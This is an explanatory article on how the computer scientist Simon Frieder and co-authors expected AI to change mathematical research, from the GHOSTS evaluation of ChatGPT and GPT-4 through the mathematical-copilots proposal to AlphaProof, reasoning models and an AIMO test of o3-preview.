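# Simon Frieder on how AI will change mathematical research and the work of mathematicians

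## Who is Simon Frieder, and what did Frieder first expect AI to do for mathematicians?

Simon Frieder is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who studies how well artificial intelligence (AI) can do mathematics. Frieder was the first author of GHOSTS, an early attempt to grade ChatGPT on university-level mathematics, and manages the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a competition for openly shared AI models. Since 2023, Frieder and various co-authors have also written about which parts of mathematicians' work AI could take over and what it would have to learn first.

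The AIMO Prize judges AI models by the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six hard problems over two days. According to *About the Prize*, the $10 million fund opened in November 2023, and half of it is for the first AI model to perform at gold-medal standard in an approved competition. Models must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that a panel of experts can grade, and their makers must share the work publicly. Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medallists, sit on the advisory committee. In *Open-Source AI4Math*, the announcement of a 2026 meet-up, Frieder writes that more than 4,000 teams entered the third round. The announcement also names Frieder as founder of the Fields Model Initiative, which offers researchers computing time and access to the best models from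 the contest, according to its *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

Most of what Frieder has published is joint work, which makes it hard to say what Frieder personally believes. The University of Oxford's *Frieder Simon : Publications* lists seven papers, all co-authored. The older ones concern predictive coding, a brain-inspired way to train neural networks, and are unrelated to mathematicians. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023), which presents the GHOSTS evaluation, has eight authors, with Frieder first and the others in random order. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper about AI assistants for research, has fourteen authors, including Gowers. According to its contributions note, Frieder was project lead and "outlined the vision, content and individual sections". Frieder alone signed a long evaluation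 report for the AIMO Prize and the abstracts of two talks, *Datasets for Math* (2025) and *AIMO Remarks* (2025). The expectations of 2023 all come from papers with several authors, so Frieder signed and probably shaped them, but they are not Frieder's alone.

### The tools in question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The LLMs that matter for 2023 are OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023) explains how LLMs work to readers with mathematical training. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4 splits "discontinuity" into "dis", "contin" and "uity"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the network then pass information between these lists, so that the last one reflects the whole text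 so far. The network uses that last list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Given the words "Prove that pi", for example, the older model GPT-2 gives "is" the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, without checking whether the resulting sentence is true.

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is software that checks proofs. A person writes a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Two widely used proof assistants are Isabelle and Lean, whose main library of formal mathematics is Mathlib. Automated theorem provers such as Vampire and E search for formal proofs without human guidance. Both kinds of software need formal input, but mathematicians write in ordinary language mixed with symbols,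 and translating a page of that into Lean takes a lot of work. Autoformalization means having a machine do the translation. If it works, an LLM can produce the ideas and the text, and a proof assistant can reject whatever is wrong.

### The GHOSTS evaluation

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most evidence of its mathematical ability came from anecdotes on social media. Existing test sets mostly covered elementary material, and several checked only a final number. Frieder and colleagues wanted to know whether such models could help a working mathematician, so they assembled GHOSTS, a dataset of 709 prompts in six subsets. Its name takes one letter from the name of each subset.

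| Subset | Prompts | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Solve exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Supply the missing part of a proof |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Solve problems from a training book for competitions |
| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Find integrals |
| MATH | 138 | Answer school competition questions |
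| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | State definitions, name an object from its description, outline the proof of a famous theorem |

Members of the research team, from holders of master's degrees to professors, graded each answer by hand from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the model had misunderstood the question, a 2 that it had understood but answered entirely wrongly, and a 5 that everything was correct. Under the grading instructions, a model that gives 3 and 6 as the prime divisors of 111 (they are 3 and 37) earns a 3. The team set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5. A second person re-graded fewer than ten randomly chosen answers from each dataset, so most ratings rest on one mathematician's judgement.

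ChatGPT failed on most of this. The version of 9 January 2023 averaged 3.20, and the version of 30 January, which OpenAI had announced as better at mathematics, averaged 3.29. In a sample of the prompts, the number of answers at each grade stayed about the same, but fewer than half of the answers that earned a 4 were to the same prompts as before. Both versions were good at recalling definitions and at naming an object from its description, and they could often fill a gap in a proof. They were poor at graduate-style exercises, olympiad problems and harder integrals. One exercise asked ChatGPT to prove that the sum of two compact sets is compact (in the plane, compact means closed and bounded). It replied that the statement was false and offered as a counterexample two line segments whose sum is a filled square, which is in fact compact. The answer earned a 2, and the grader recorded the model's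 apparent confidence as high. The models almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averaged 4.15, but on a much smaller test of 170 prompts. The team chose ten prompts from each of the dataset's 17 files so that ChatGPT's ratings on the ten had the same average and spread as its ratings on the whole file. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* says that all three models received all 709 prompts. This appears to be a mistake, because the GHOSTS paper's total of 1,636 ratings is correct only if GPT-4 received 170 prompts and two versions of ChatGPT each received 709 plus 24 reworded ones.

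On those 170 prompts, GPT-4 passed every file except the olympiad problems and chapter 2 of Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, a standard graduate text. Ten answers per file is weak evidence about any one topic. The general pattern is more believable, since the ratings roughly matched how mathematicians would rank the exercises by difficulty. Frieder and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could handle undergraduate mathematics, with mistakes, and that anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam "would be better off copying from your average peer". The olympiad result has become outdated fastest, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems two years later, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

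The team also compared the chatbots with specialised systems. A neural network that other researchers had built for integration solved nearly all of its 500 test integrals. On a sample from the same source, ChatGPT averaged 2.51 and GPT-4 averaged 3.50. GPT-4 compared better on school competition questions. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on technical papers (Quanta Magazine, 2023), had scored about 50% on the collection the questions came from. ChatGPT gave perfect answers to 29% of its questions, while GPT-4, a general-purpose model, gave perfect answers to 70% of its 40. Forty questions is a small sample, but the result was an early sign that a general model might overtake one with special training in mathematics.

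### Why not ask for the whole proof?

Frieder, Julius Berner, Philipp Petersen and Thomas Lukasiewicz published *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* in *International Mathematical News* in December 2023. All four had worked on GHOSTS, and they used its results to advise colleagues. They recommended against the most obvious use of an LLM, which is to paste in a theorem and ask for a proof. Their main reason was a short calculation.

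A single wrong statement very likely invalidates a proof. Suppose that the model has a fixed chance ε of going wrong at each token, and that an error at one token has no bearing on errors at the others. Then a text of n tokens contains no error with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn),

which falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Frieder and colleagues attach no numbers to this. Take ε to be 0.1%, purely as an illustration. A proof of 1,000 tokens then comes out clean about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens about 0.7% of the time. To get the longer proof right nine times in ten, the model would need an error rate of roughly one token in 47,000.

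The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Most tokens in a proof are routine, and the main risk of error is in a few hard steps. If a proof has ten such steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about 60% of the time, whether it runs to 1,000 tokens or 5,000. An error also makes later ones more likely, since each token depends on the text before it. For a given average error rate, more proofs are free of errors when the mistakes cluster in some of them.

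The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Frieder and colleagues list this as a separate weakness of LLMs, which typically do not return to a statement once they have made it, whereas a mathematician sketches, skips the easy parts and revises. But the exponential decline depends on this weakness, because it holds only as long as nobody catches the mistakes. Reasoning models, LLMs that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, therefore later weakened the argument. A reliable outside checker would also improve the odds, because it could pick out a correct proof from many attempts. At a success rate of 0.7%, a hundred attempts would include at least one correct proof about half the time, provided that the model does not keep making the same mistake.

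As evidence that length was the problem, Frieder and his co-authors cite a 2021 experiment in which an LLM computed more accurately when told to skip the intermediate steps. Their own data are less clear. For about a fifth of the olympiad problems, the GHOSTS team reworded the prompt, either telling ChatGPT to go step by step or stating the task more explicitly. Wrong statements and miscalculations became rarer, faulty logic became more common, and the average rating rose slightly. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than ChatGPT and got better marks. Because GPT-4 was also stronger in other ways, these results don't refute the argument, but they do suggest that token count was a poor guide to where these systems would fail. The argument seems to me a sound reason not to trust a 2023 chatbot with a long proof in one go, whatever the exact error rate, and Frieder and his co-authors used it only for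 that. It would be weak evidence of a limit on LLMs in general.

 

The advice does not depend on any particular error rate, and the authors had other reasons for it. LLMs sometimes prove a similar statement instead of the one they were given. Asked for a function that is continuous at exactly one point, ChatGPT produced one that is discontinuous at exactly one point, probably because that question is much more common in its training text. A model may also use stronger assumptions than the theorem allows without stating them. It also has no built-in calculator, so it gets large sums wrong unless it can use outside software.

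### Four uses, and their risks

Frieder and colleagues therefore recommended keeping a mathematician in the loop, and they named four ways to do so. The best supported is literature search, where the mathematician asks the model for a definition, the established name of a half-remembered concept, or a reference. The models had scored highest on this kind of task in GHOSTS, although the 78 prompts for it centred on functional analysis and topology and tested definitions and famous theorems more than references. Frieder and colleagues warned that LLMs invent plausible material, so the user has to verify each answer. They also warned that, over time, a model could keep recommending over-hyped articles and make good work that few people cite harder to find.

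An LLM can also brainstorm by outlining how a proof might go. Its suggestions will lean towards the most standard ideas. Frieder and his co-authors thought these would be of little use to an expert but could be very valuable to someone entering a new area.

For proof-checking, the user asks the model to find mistakes in a finished argument. A mathematician can often tell at once whether a reported mistake is real, so false alarms waste little time. But if the model reports no mistakes, the proof may still be wrong, because the model will tend to notice surface errors and miss deep ones. GHOSTS had no task of this kind, so the recommendation is based more on judgement than on measurement.

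In collaborative writing, the model drafts part of a proof and improves it as the user responds. For this use, Frieder and the other authors could cite a study with real users, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), which Frieder co-authored. Participants tried to solve problems with the help of InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, and mostly asked for definitions, general mathematical facts and proof steps. Some of them believed they had solved a problem when they had not. This finding raises a difficulty for all four uses, since each relies on a person who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

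Proof assistants do not have this weakness, and Frieder and his co-authors expected LLMs to be combined with them. They anticipated LLMs built specifically to prove theorems, and named pairing LLM-written proofs with interactive theorem provers as one way to get there, calling the first steps "very promising". Frieder was already working on the groundwork. *LLM vs ITP* (Frieder et al., 2023) compared the mathematical knowledge of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with the contents of proof assistant libraries, on the reasoning that a model needs to know the mathematics before it can formalize it. The conference listing of that work, *LLMs vs ITPs*, refers to an "accelerating trend" of merging the two technologies. Of the expectations from 2023, this was the most specific about method, but it included no date.

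### The forecast of December 2023

"Currently, LLMs are not on a trajectory to replace mathematicians," Frieder and colleagues wrote at the end of the paper. But they expected simple exercises, homework and individual steps in research to be "gradually supported by automation or become obsolete", and they thought this would be a challenge for teaching as well as research.

Their evidence for the reassuring part was GPT-4's trouble with Rudin's exercises and a study in which ChatGPT did worse than people in a programming contest. Both show how good the models were in 2023 but not how fast they were improving, which a claim about a trajectory has to address. Frieder and his coauthors had themselves found that GPT-4 nearly doubled the share of perfect answers within months, which suggested fast improvement. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was producing new results on decades-old open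 problems, as Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026). The word "currently" keeps the sentence from being plainly false but also makes it largely uninformative about the years that followed.

The expectation about exercises and research steps was the bolder one, and it has held up better. It is also vague, because "supported by automation" and "become obsolete" would change a mathematician's job in very different ways. Frieder and his co-authors did not say which steps they meant, when the change would happen, or what mathematicians would have left to do if more and more steps disappeared. In 2023 they described the likely outcome as a "promising synergy" between people and machines, with the human choosing the questions to put to the model and judging its answers.

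## What should a mathematical copilot do, and where do Lean and automated provers fit?

In December 2023 Frieder and colleagues advised mathematicians on using the chatbots they already had. Around the same time, in an article for Oxford's computer science department, Frieder predicted that digitalisation would soon enter mathematical research after centuries of pen and paper. *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, which Frieder and colleagues first posted in December 2024, goes further than these two texts by describing the tools that would bring this change about. It is mainly for machine learning researchers and mostly about datasets, but its advice about data depends on a view of which systems are possible and in what order they will arrive. Jonas Bayer helped Frieder with the parts on formal mathematics, and Jacob Loader and Gowers helped with those on motivated proofs.

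### Narrow models, copilots and universal models

Frieder and colleagues sort AI systems for mathematics by how much they interact with people. A narrow model handles one precisely defined domain or problem. Its user needs specialist knowledge, such as a formal input language, and the model cannot explain its answers or hold a conversation. Examples include AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems; its successor Newclid, which Frieder helped to write; and a statistical model used to look for patterns in data about knots.

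A mathematical copilot is a general-purpose assistant that communicates in natural language, reads images, works in any area of mathematics and calls other software when needed, including narrow models. Its jobs range from searching the literature to looking for counterexamples. Frieder and his co-authors saw LLMs as early predecessors of copilots and thought existing techniques could bring them closer to being copilots. Numina, which won the first AIMO Progress Prize, turned mathematical questions into Python code so that ordinary software did the calculations.

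Frieder and colleagues expected a mathematical copilot to do much more than the products already called copilots. Lean Copilot, for example, lets users of Lean run language models inside the proof assistant. *Towards Large Language Models as Copilots for Theorem Proving in Lean* justified keeping a person involved on the grounds that autonomous provers struggled with new and difficult theorems. Frieder and colleagues agreed that a person should be involved, but they saw Lean Copilot as help with a narrow technical task.

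A universal model would need hardly any help. Given a mathematical result, it would prove or refute it, comment on variants with slightly different hypotheses, and develop new theory by itself. Frieder and his co-authors expected such systems to be the true successors of automated theorem provers. In December 2024 they judged universal models "currently out of reach", because such models are "contingent on" copilots. Once copilots existed, developers could perhaps run them in automated loops, as another team had recently done with an "AI Scientist" that wrote machine learning papers. Frieder and his co-authors drew no sharp boundaries between narrow models, copilots and universal models, and placed most existing systems between the first two.

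The copilot is also the part of this scheme that Frieder has promoted alone. *A Roadmap for Math Copilots* (Frieder, 2025), the abstract of a May 2025 talk, describes copilots as "the envisioned successors to the current generation of LLMs". Frieder planned to show which benchmarks were missing and to invite the audience to contribute to a new one, BeyondProof. The abstract does not mention universal models.

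### Why correct proofs are not enough

Frieder and colleagues wanted a copilot to improve its user's understanding and lead the user towards new discoveries, as well as supply correct proofs, because they thought it "unlikely that mathematics will soon be reduced purely to proof search". Their example of work beyond proof search is finding the right definitions, those that make a theory clear and easy to follow. A proof search starts from a statement, and somebody has to choose the concepts in that statement. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition was worth making.

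Their account of knot theory illustrates the point better than the remark about definitions does. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Topologists show that two knots are different by computing an invariant, a quantity that stays the same however one deforms the loop, and finding that its values for the two knots differ. But someone has to invent the invariant, and researchers in this field often do so before looking for applications. Choosing applications that matter takes what the paper calls "sophisticated intuition and a global vision".

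The choice of representation also matters. For example, a program that untangles a loop that is not knotted may have to add crossings before it can remove them all if it works with ordinary flat drawings. If it uses another kind of drawing, called a grid diagram, it never has to add any, although each step is more complicated.

These examples show that mathematicians do more than search for proofs. They are weaker evidence that machines will be slow to learn the rest, and "soon" doesn't specify a date. Understanding also has a practical benefit regardless of any forecast, because a user who can follow an argument is more likely to avoid the false confidence of some participants in the 2023 chatbot study.

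### What finished proofs leave out

LLMs learn mathematics from textbooks and articles, which present it in its finished form. Journals have rewarded condensed proofs, partly because of page limits, so authors leave out the failed attempts, the intermediate conjectures and the counterexamples they looked for and did not find. A copilot has to help with this omitted work. Frieder and colleagues therefore conclude that finished proofs give a model too little to learn from, and that researchers should collect process data, meaning records of how people find mathematics.

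Benchmarks had the same gap. A score on GSM8K or MATH, the two most popular sets of school-level problems, doesn't show where the reasoning failed, and Frieder and his co-authors call them "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice". They also objected to testing a model on one question at a time. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* had made the same objection in 2023. The only dataset they knew of that covered any of the daily work of research was the literature-search part of GHOSTS.

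Frieder and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs see some mathematics in progress, because their initial training text includes blogs and question-and-answer sites where mathematicians discuss half-formed ideas. But the quality of this text varies, which makes it a weak signal, and they wrote that a strong copilot would "likely" need further training on a large, carefully chosen collection of workflow steps. This part of their argument has the least evidence, since they did not train a model on process data and compare it with one trained without it.

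Collecting such data would also be hard. They suggest starting with transcripts of lectures, seminars and panel discussions, and mention videos of Gowers thinking aloud as he solves competition problems. Lectures tend to lag behind research, however. Conversations at conferences are more current, but mathematicians would have to agree to be recorded.

### Workflows as training data

A workflow, in the paper, is a sequence of small tasks that mathematicians often carry out together. Literature search is the most general example. Suppose that a mathematician counts the solutions of a problem in small cases and gets 1, 4 and 44. The *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* lists several sequences that contain these numbers. Some count paths in a lattice, and another consists of products of Lucas numbers, which are relatives of the Fibonacci numbers. The mathematician then has to judge which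 match, if any, has a real connection to the problem. Frieder and colleagues write this as three steps:

choose an object to search for → find work that describes it → assess whether the work is relevant.

They hoped that LLMs could do the same for objects that have no encyclopedia, such as an unusual topology on a space of functions, which earlier authors may have described in different words. Training examples might come from existing papers. Works cited in a proof would count as relevant, and other works about the same object would mostly count as irrelevant. These examples would be easy to collect, but mathematicians sometimes fail to cite a relevant paper because they have never heard of it. The model would then learn to overlook the papers a copilot most needs to find.

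Another example, from differential equations, is easier to turn into data. To find out how fast a solution u can grow, a mathematician picks some quantity E that depends on u, differentiates it, and tries to bound the derivative by a multiple of E. Take the equation u′ = u cos u, as a simple illustration, and let E = u². Then

E′ = 2uu′ = 2u² cos u ≤ 2E,

so E grows no faster than e^(2t), and u no faster than e^t. One data point would hold the equation, the chosen quantity, its derivative, the bound and the final inequality, with varied prose connecting them. Software can do the calculus. The mathematician's contribution is the guess E = u², and in harder problems several guesses may fail before one works.

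Frieder and his co-authors admit that longer workflows are a problem, because the number of examples needed to cover every combination of options grows exponentially with the number of steps. They break the construction of one modern type of topological invariant into eight steps. With only three options at each step, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A model might need far fewer examples if it could learn the steps separately and combine them, but then it is less clear why it would need records of whole workflows.

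### Motivated proofs

The paper's most concrete proposal is the motivated proof, which makes clear where each step comes from. The idea is from the mathematician George Pólya, who discussed motivation in proofs in 1949. One of the paper's examples is the claim that some polynomial P satisfies P(n) = 0 + 1 + … + n for every whole number n ≥ 0.

An unmotivated proof starts with the formula P(n) = n(n + 1)/2. The formula is right for n = 0. If it is right for n, then adding the next term gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it is right for n + 1, and by induction it holds for every n. The reader can check every line and still not know how anyone thought of the formula.

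A motivated proof treats P as an unknown. The sum has n + 1 terms, none larger than n, so it is at most n² + n. P therefore has degree at most 2, and we can write P(n) = a + bn + cn². For n = 0, 1 and 2 the sums are 0, 1 and 3, which gives

a = 0, b + c = 1, 2b + 4c = 3.

The solution is b = c = 1/2. Induction then confirms the formula for all n, as before. The proof is longer, but a reader could use the same method to find a formula for the sum of the first n squares.

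Frieder and colleagues also wanted to test models on motivated proofs. Most published proofs are not fully motivated, so a model could not simply recite one, and brute-force search would help it less. They conjectured that a model able to write motivated proofs would cope better with new problems, but called this speculative.

In a small trial, they asked OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2 for motivated proofs of five elementary results. Both models' proofs often disguised the unexplained step. One result was Cantor's theorem, that no function from a set to the collection of its subsets can reach every subset. The proof uses the set of elements that do not belong to the subset assigned to them. o1-preview introduced this idea with the words "An important question arises" without explaining why it arises.

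The models then judged 18 proofs, three times each. o1-preview recognised the motivated proofs in all 24 attempts and rejected the unmotivated ones in 28 of 30. Llama recognised the motivated proofs in 22 of 24 attempts but rejected the unmotivated ones in only 11 of 30. All these results come from five theorems, so they are at most a sign that the task is feasible, and Frieder and his co-authors claimed no more than that.

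A motivated proof also differs somewhat from the process data that the rest of the paper asks for. The proof above explains how someone could have found the formula, which is excellent for teaching, but its author knew the answer in advance, and it contains none of the failed attempts that a record of real research would include.

### What Lean can supply

Frieder and his co-authors saw formal and ordinary mathematics as complementary. They knew of no trustworthy automatic grader for ordinary proofs, whereas Lean can check formal proofs automatically and safely. Formal libraries also already include some research-level results, but they named three problems with using these libraries to train and test models.

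Automation has shaped the libraries of formal proofs. People who write these proofs rely on tactics, commands that make the proof assistant work out part of a proof by itself. Isabelle's Sledgehammer goes further and passes a statement to several automated theorem provers. Users therefore tend to break a proof into pieces until the software can finish each one, and the result may look little like a textbook argument. A model trained on such proofs may become good at calling tactics without learning much of the mathematics.

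As evidence, they cite an experiment in *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024), which their co-author Sean Welleck helped write. The experiment tested models on about 50 theorems from an introductory textbook that disables Lean's strongest tactics. Hu and colleagues' best-trained model proved 41.18% of the theorems with those tactics enabled and 27.45% without them, a loss of about seven theorems. They also report a fall from 11.76% to 7.84% for another model, but elsewhere they put that model's score on the same textbook at 27.45%, so this comparison is doubtful.

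The main result supports the suspicion about tactics. But the model was small and had trained on Mathlib, which uses tactics throughout, so it is not surprising that it relied on them. The finding also matters more for measuring a model's ability than for judging its usefulness, since a working mathematician has no reason to turn tactics off. Frieder and his co-authors recommended adding test sets of proofs written without automation.

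Formal libraries also contain a lot of duplication, which makes it difficult to test models on them. Mathlib has a separate lemma for a + b + (c + d) = a + c + (b + d), although it follows easily from the basic laws of addition. Isabelle's main archive holds at least five separate developments of category theory. If researchers split such a library at random into training and test sets, a model may pass the test by restating something it has already seen. Frieder and colleagues preferred to test models on areas of mathematics that nobody had formalized before.

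Finally, autoformalization needs examples of the same mathematics in both ordinary language and formal code, and there are too few of them. One common test set had a few hundred, and the largest recent effort had about 57,000, still far less than the informal mathematics available to LLMs. *TheoremLlama* (2024), a paper on training LLMs to write Lean, describes the same shortage.

Frieder had already examined whether missing knowledge was the obstacle to autoformalization. In *LLM vs ITP*, a 2023 workshop paper, Frieder et al. randomly chose 50 theorems from a well-known list of 100 that proof-assistant developers use to track progress. Given only a theorem's name, GPT-4 stated the theorem correctly in 94% of cases and explained the concepts involved in 98%. It gave a satisfactory proof in 68%, but not for Pythagoras's theorem. The theorems were famous, and the marking was lenient, since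 a flawed proof could pass if the grader thought further conversation would fix it. Frieder and his co-authors were satisfied that, on this list, LLMs contained as much knowledge as the formal libraries. This suggests that for standard material, the difficulty was in translation or reasoning.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, was among the critics of the emphasis on natural language. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, he conjectured that LLMs trained on natural language alone would never reason reliably at a professional level, and argued that proof assistants were necessary. Frieder and his co-authors wanted both natural-language and formal data, so they and Kontorovich disagree mainly about which shortage is more urgent.

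Lean also has a limitation beyond their three problems. Rémy Degenne pointed out in a 2026 talk, *Can We Accelerate Formal Mathematics with AI?*, that Lean can only check mathematics someone can express in it, and that large parts of current research rest on concepts nobody has formalized. A copilot for those areas would have to work without a formal checker, at least for now.

The outlook for readability, however, may be better than Frieder and colleagues suggested. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, shows in the slides *Lean* how an AI can write a plain explanation next to a formal proof. His example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, is only a modest test because it is easy to explain.

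### The warning from older provers

Computer scientists have been building automated theorem provers and proof assistants for decades, also hoping to help working mathematicians. According to Frieder and colleagues, mathematicians did not widely adopt the automated provers, although both technologies became valuable for automating software. They took this as a warning that tools may not interest research mathematicians unless computer scientists and mathematicians work "in lockstep", so they wanted datasets based on what mathematicians do all day.

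The warning is sensible, but the paper offers little history to support it. Its only evidence is a 2012 remark that certain efforts had reached a "plateau". The paper presents it as a remark about making the tools easier to use, but it was about how efficiently Sledgehammer translated problems for automated provers. Sledgehammer is a partial counterexample, because Isabelle users routinely call on it, and automated provers did therefore find a place in mathematics as a component of another tool.

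Another, simpler explanation for the lack of interest is that proof assistants take a lot of work to learn, since each has its own language and syntax. *StepProof* (2025), a paper on checking ordinary proofs step by step, gives this explanation. If this was the main barrier, an LLM that writes the formal code could remove it, even if its developers never studied how mathematicians work.

### Do copilots have to come first?

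The claim that published proofs hide how people found them is well supported, and so is the claim that the benchmarks of 2024 did not measure most of a mathematician's work. The claim about the order of development is less well supported. Frieder and colleagues argue that a copilot could become a universal model because someone could run it in a loop, but they give no reason why a universal model could not come about in another way. Such a model would not obviously need to read images or adapt its explanations to a confused user. By 2026 developers were working on autonomous and interactive provers in parallel, as *OpenProver* (2026) describes.

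They also assume that process data has to come from people, but their own paper describes programs that look for counterexamples by reinforcement learning, trying many moves and learning from the ones that succeed. Such a program produces a record of its failures and successes without a mathematician having to write anything down. This works when a computer can easily check success, as it can for a counterexample or a Lean proof.

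The best defence of their ordering is that a universal model would develop theories as well as prove theorems. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but can't judge whether a definition is good, so a system might have to learn that judgement from people, perhaps by working alongside them. Frieder and his co-authors don't make this argument explicitly, but it fits what they write about definitions. For proofs alone, their conclusion leaves open whether a "purely formal approach together with ingenious proof search techniques" might succeed without human-annotated proofs. If it did, a machine could prove hard theorems before anyone had built a good copilot and still depend on people to decide which theorems and definitions were worth pursuing.

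## Did AlphaProof and reasoning models change Frieder's expectations?

In December 2024, Frieder and colleagues left open whether a purely formal approach could succeed. One such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, had already contributed to a silver-medal-standard result on olympiad problems in July. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Frieder does not appear to have commented publicly on AlphaProof, or on o1 beyond the small trial of motivated proofs. Frieder is known to have admitted surprise only about a later OpenAI model, o3-preview, which Frieder tested for the AIMO Prize in March 2025. That test raised Frieder's estimate of what LLMs could do, but Frieder's complaints about benchmarks and training data stayed much the same.

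### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) explained that AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Given a statement in Lean, the language model proposes a step, Lean checks it and returns whatever is left to prove, and the program searches through many possible sequences of steps. Completed proofs become training data, so the model gets better at proposing steps and can attempt harder problems. Because Lean can check whether a proof is finished, AlphaProof can learn from its own proofs, much as a chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who has won. This matters because people have written few formal proofs, a shortage that had held back earlier work of this kind.

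At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. But they did not work under contest conditions. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the research paper on AlphaProof, reports several days of computing time.

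AlphaProof is close to a narrow model in the copilots paper's scheme, since its user has to supply formal input and cannot discuss the answer with it. Five months after the silver medal, Frieder and colleagues still described solving olympiad-level problems as something specialised systems could do. Their example was the older AlphaGeometry, which had solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. They thought 30 problems were too few to compare it accurately with other models.

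They also had a general reason not to infer too much from olympiad results. Mathematics can be hard because its objects are abstract, as in algebraic geometry, where one definition may rest on several layers of earlier ones. It can also be hard because a proof takes ingenuity, even if a school pupil could understand the statement. Olympiads test ingenuity and almost no abstraction, so a machine could win medals and still be unable to follow a research seminar.

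That is a fair reason for caution about the medal, but AlphaProof was also relevant to the paper's argument about data. Steve Newman wrote in October 2024 that AlphaProof and o1 both relied on training data that showed the path to a solution as well as the solution, and that neither owed its progress to greater scale. If Newman was right, Frieder and colleagues were correct that finished proofs teach a model too little, but AlphaProof produced the missing steps itself, as did the counterexample searches in their own paper.

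### Models that go back over their work

Reasoning models can revise their work, which weakens Frieder's 2023 argument against asking an LLM for a whole proof. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, and the model can check a claim, give up on an approach and try another within its chain of intermediate steps.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Take again the proof with ten hard steps, each right 95% of the time, which succeeds about 60% of the time without revision. Now suppose that the model notices 80% of its wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and redoes a step whenever it notices a mistake. Each step then ends up right with probability

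0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.99,

and the proof succeeds about 90% of the time. For a proof with a hundred hard steps, the chance rises from under 1% to about 35%. Success still becomes less likely as the proof gets longer, but much more slowly, and the rate of decline depends on how many of its own errors the model notices.

The July 2025 IMO was a good test of this because a Google model tackled the problems without needing them translated into a proof assistant's language. According to Google DeepMind (2025), an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The IMO's president reported that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed the olympiad part of GHOSTS.

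Research problems are harder for the models. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the models of 2026 are still often wrong but sound convincingly confident. They may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The GHOSTS graders had complained of the same confidence three years earlier. So the 2023 advice to have a mathematician check the proof still holds, even though the calculation behind that advice no longer does.

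### The test of o3-preview

Frieder had good reason to want a test on new problems. By late 2024 an open reasoning model called QwQ had scored over 90% on MATH, a collection of school competition questions. MATH's makers would put that score level with an IMO gold medallist's. Frieder and colleagues noted that nobody had reported checking whether QwQ had seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. They recommended that the makers of large test sets keep some problems secret. But testing a commercial model can compromise even secret problems, because the company may add any problem it receives through its online service to the training data for its next model.

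In March 2025, Frieder tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, on 50 of the secret problems from the second AIMO Progress Prize. The AIMO Prize published the results in September 2025, in an evaluation report signed only by Frieder.

| System | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 43 |
| o3-preview, medium compute | 46 |
| o3-preview, high compute | 47 |
| o3-preview, counting second-ranked answers | 50 |
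| Each of the two best open models, on better hardware than in the contest | 35 |

The low-compute version cost less than $1 a problem and still solved eight more than either open model. Extra computing power raised the total by only three or four problems, too few to say much about its value. The score of 50 is more interesting because it means that o3-preview had the right answer to every problem among its top two, but sometimes ranked a wrong one first. The remaining difficulty on these problems was mostly in choosing between answers.

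Frieder's report describes "better performance than we expected". This is the clearest sign in the record that a result changed Frieder's view of what LLMs could do, although it is unclear who else "we" includes. It is also hard to judge how surprised they were, since neither the 2023 advice to mathematicians nor the copilots paper included a forecast score for a contest like this one.

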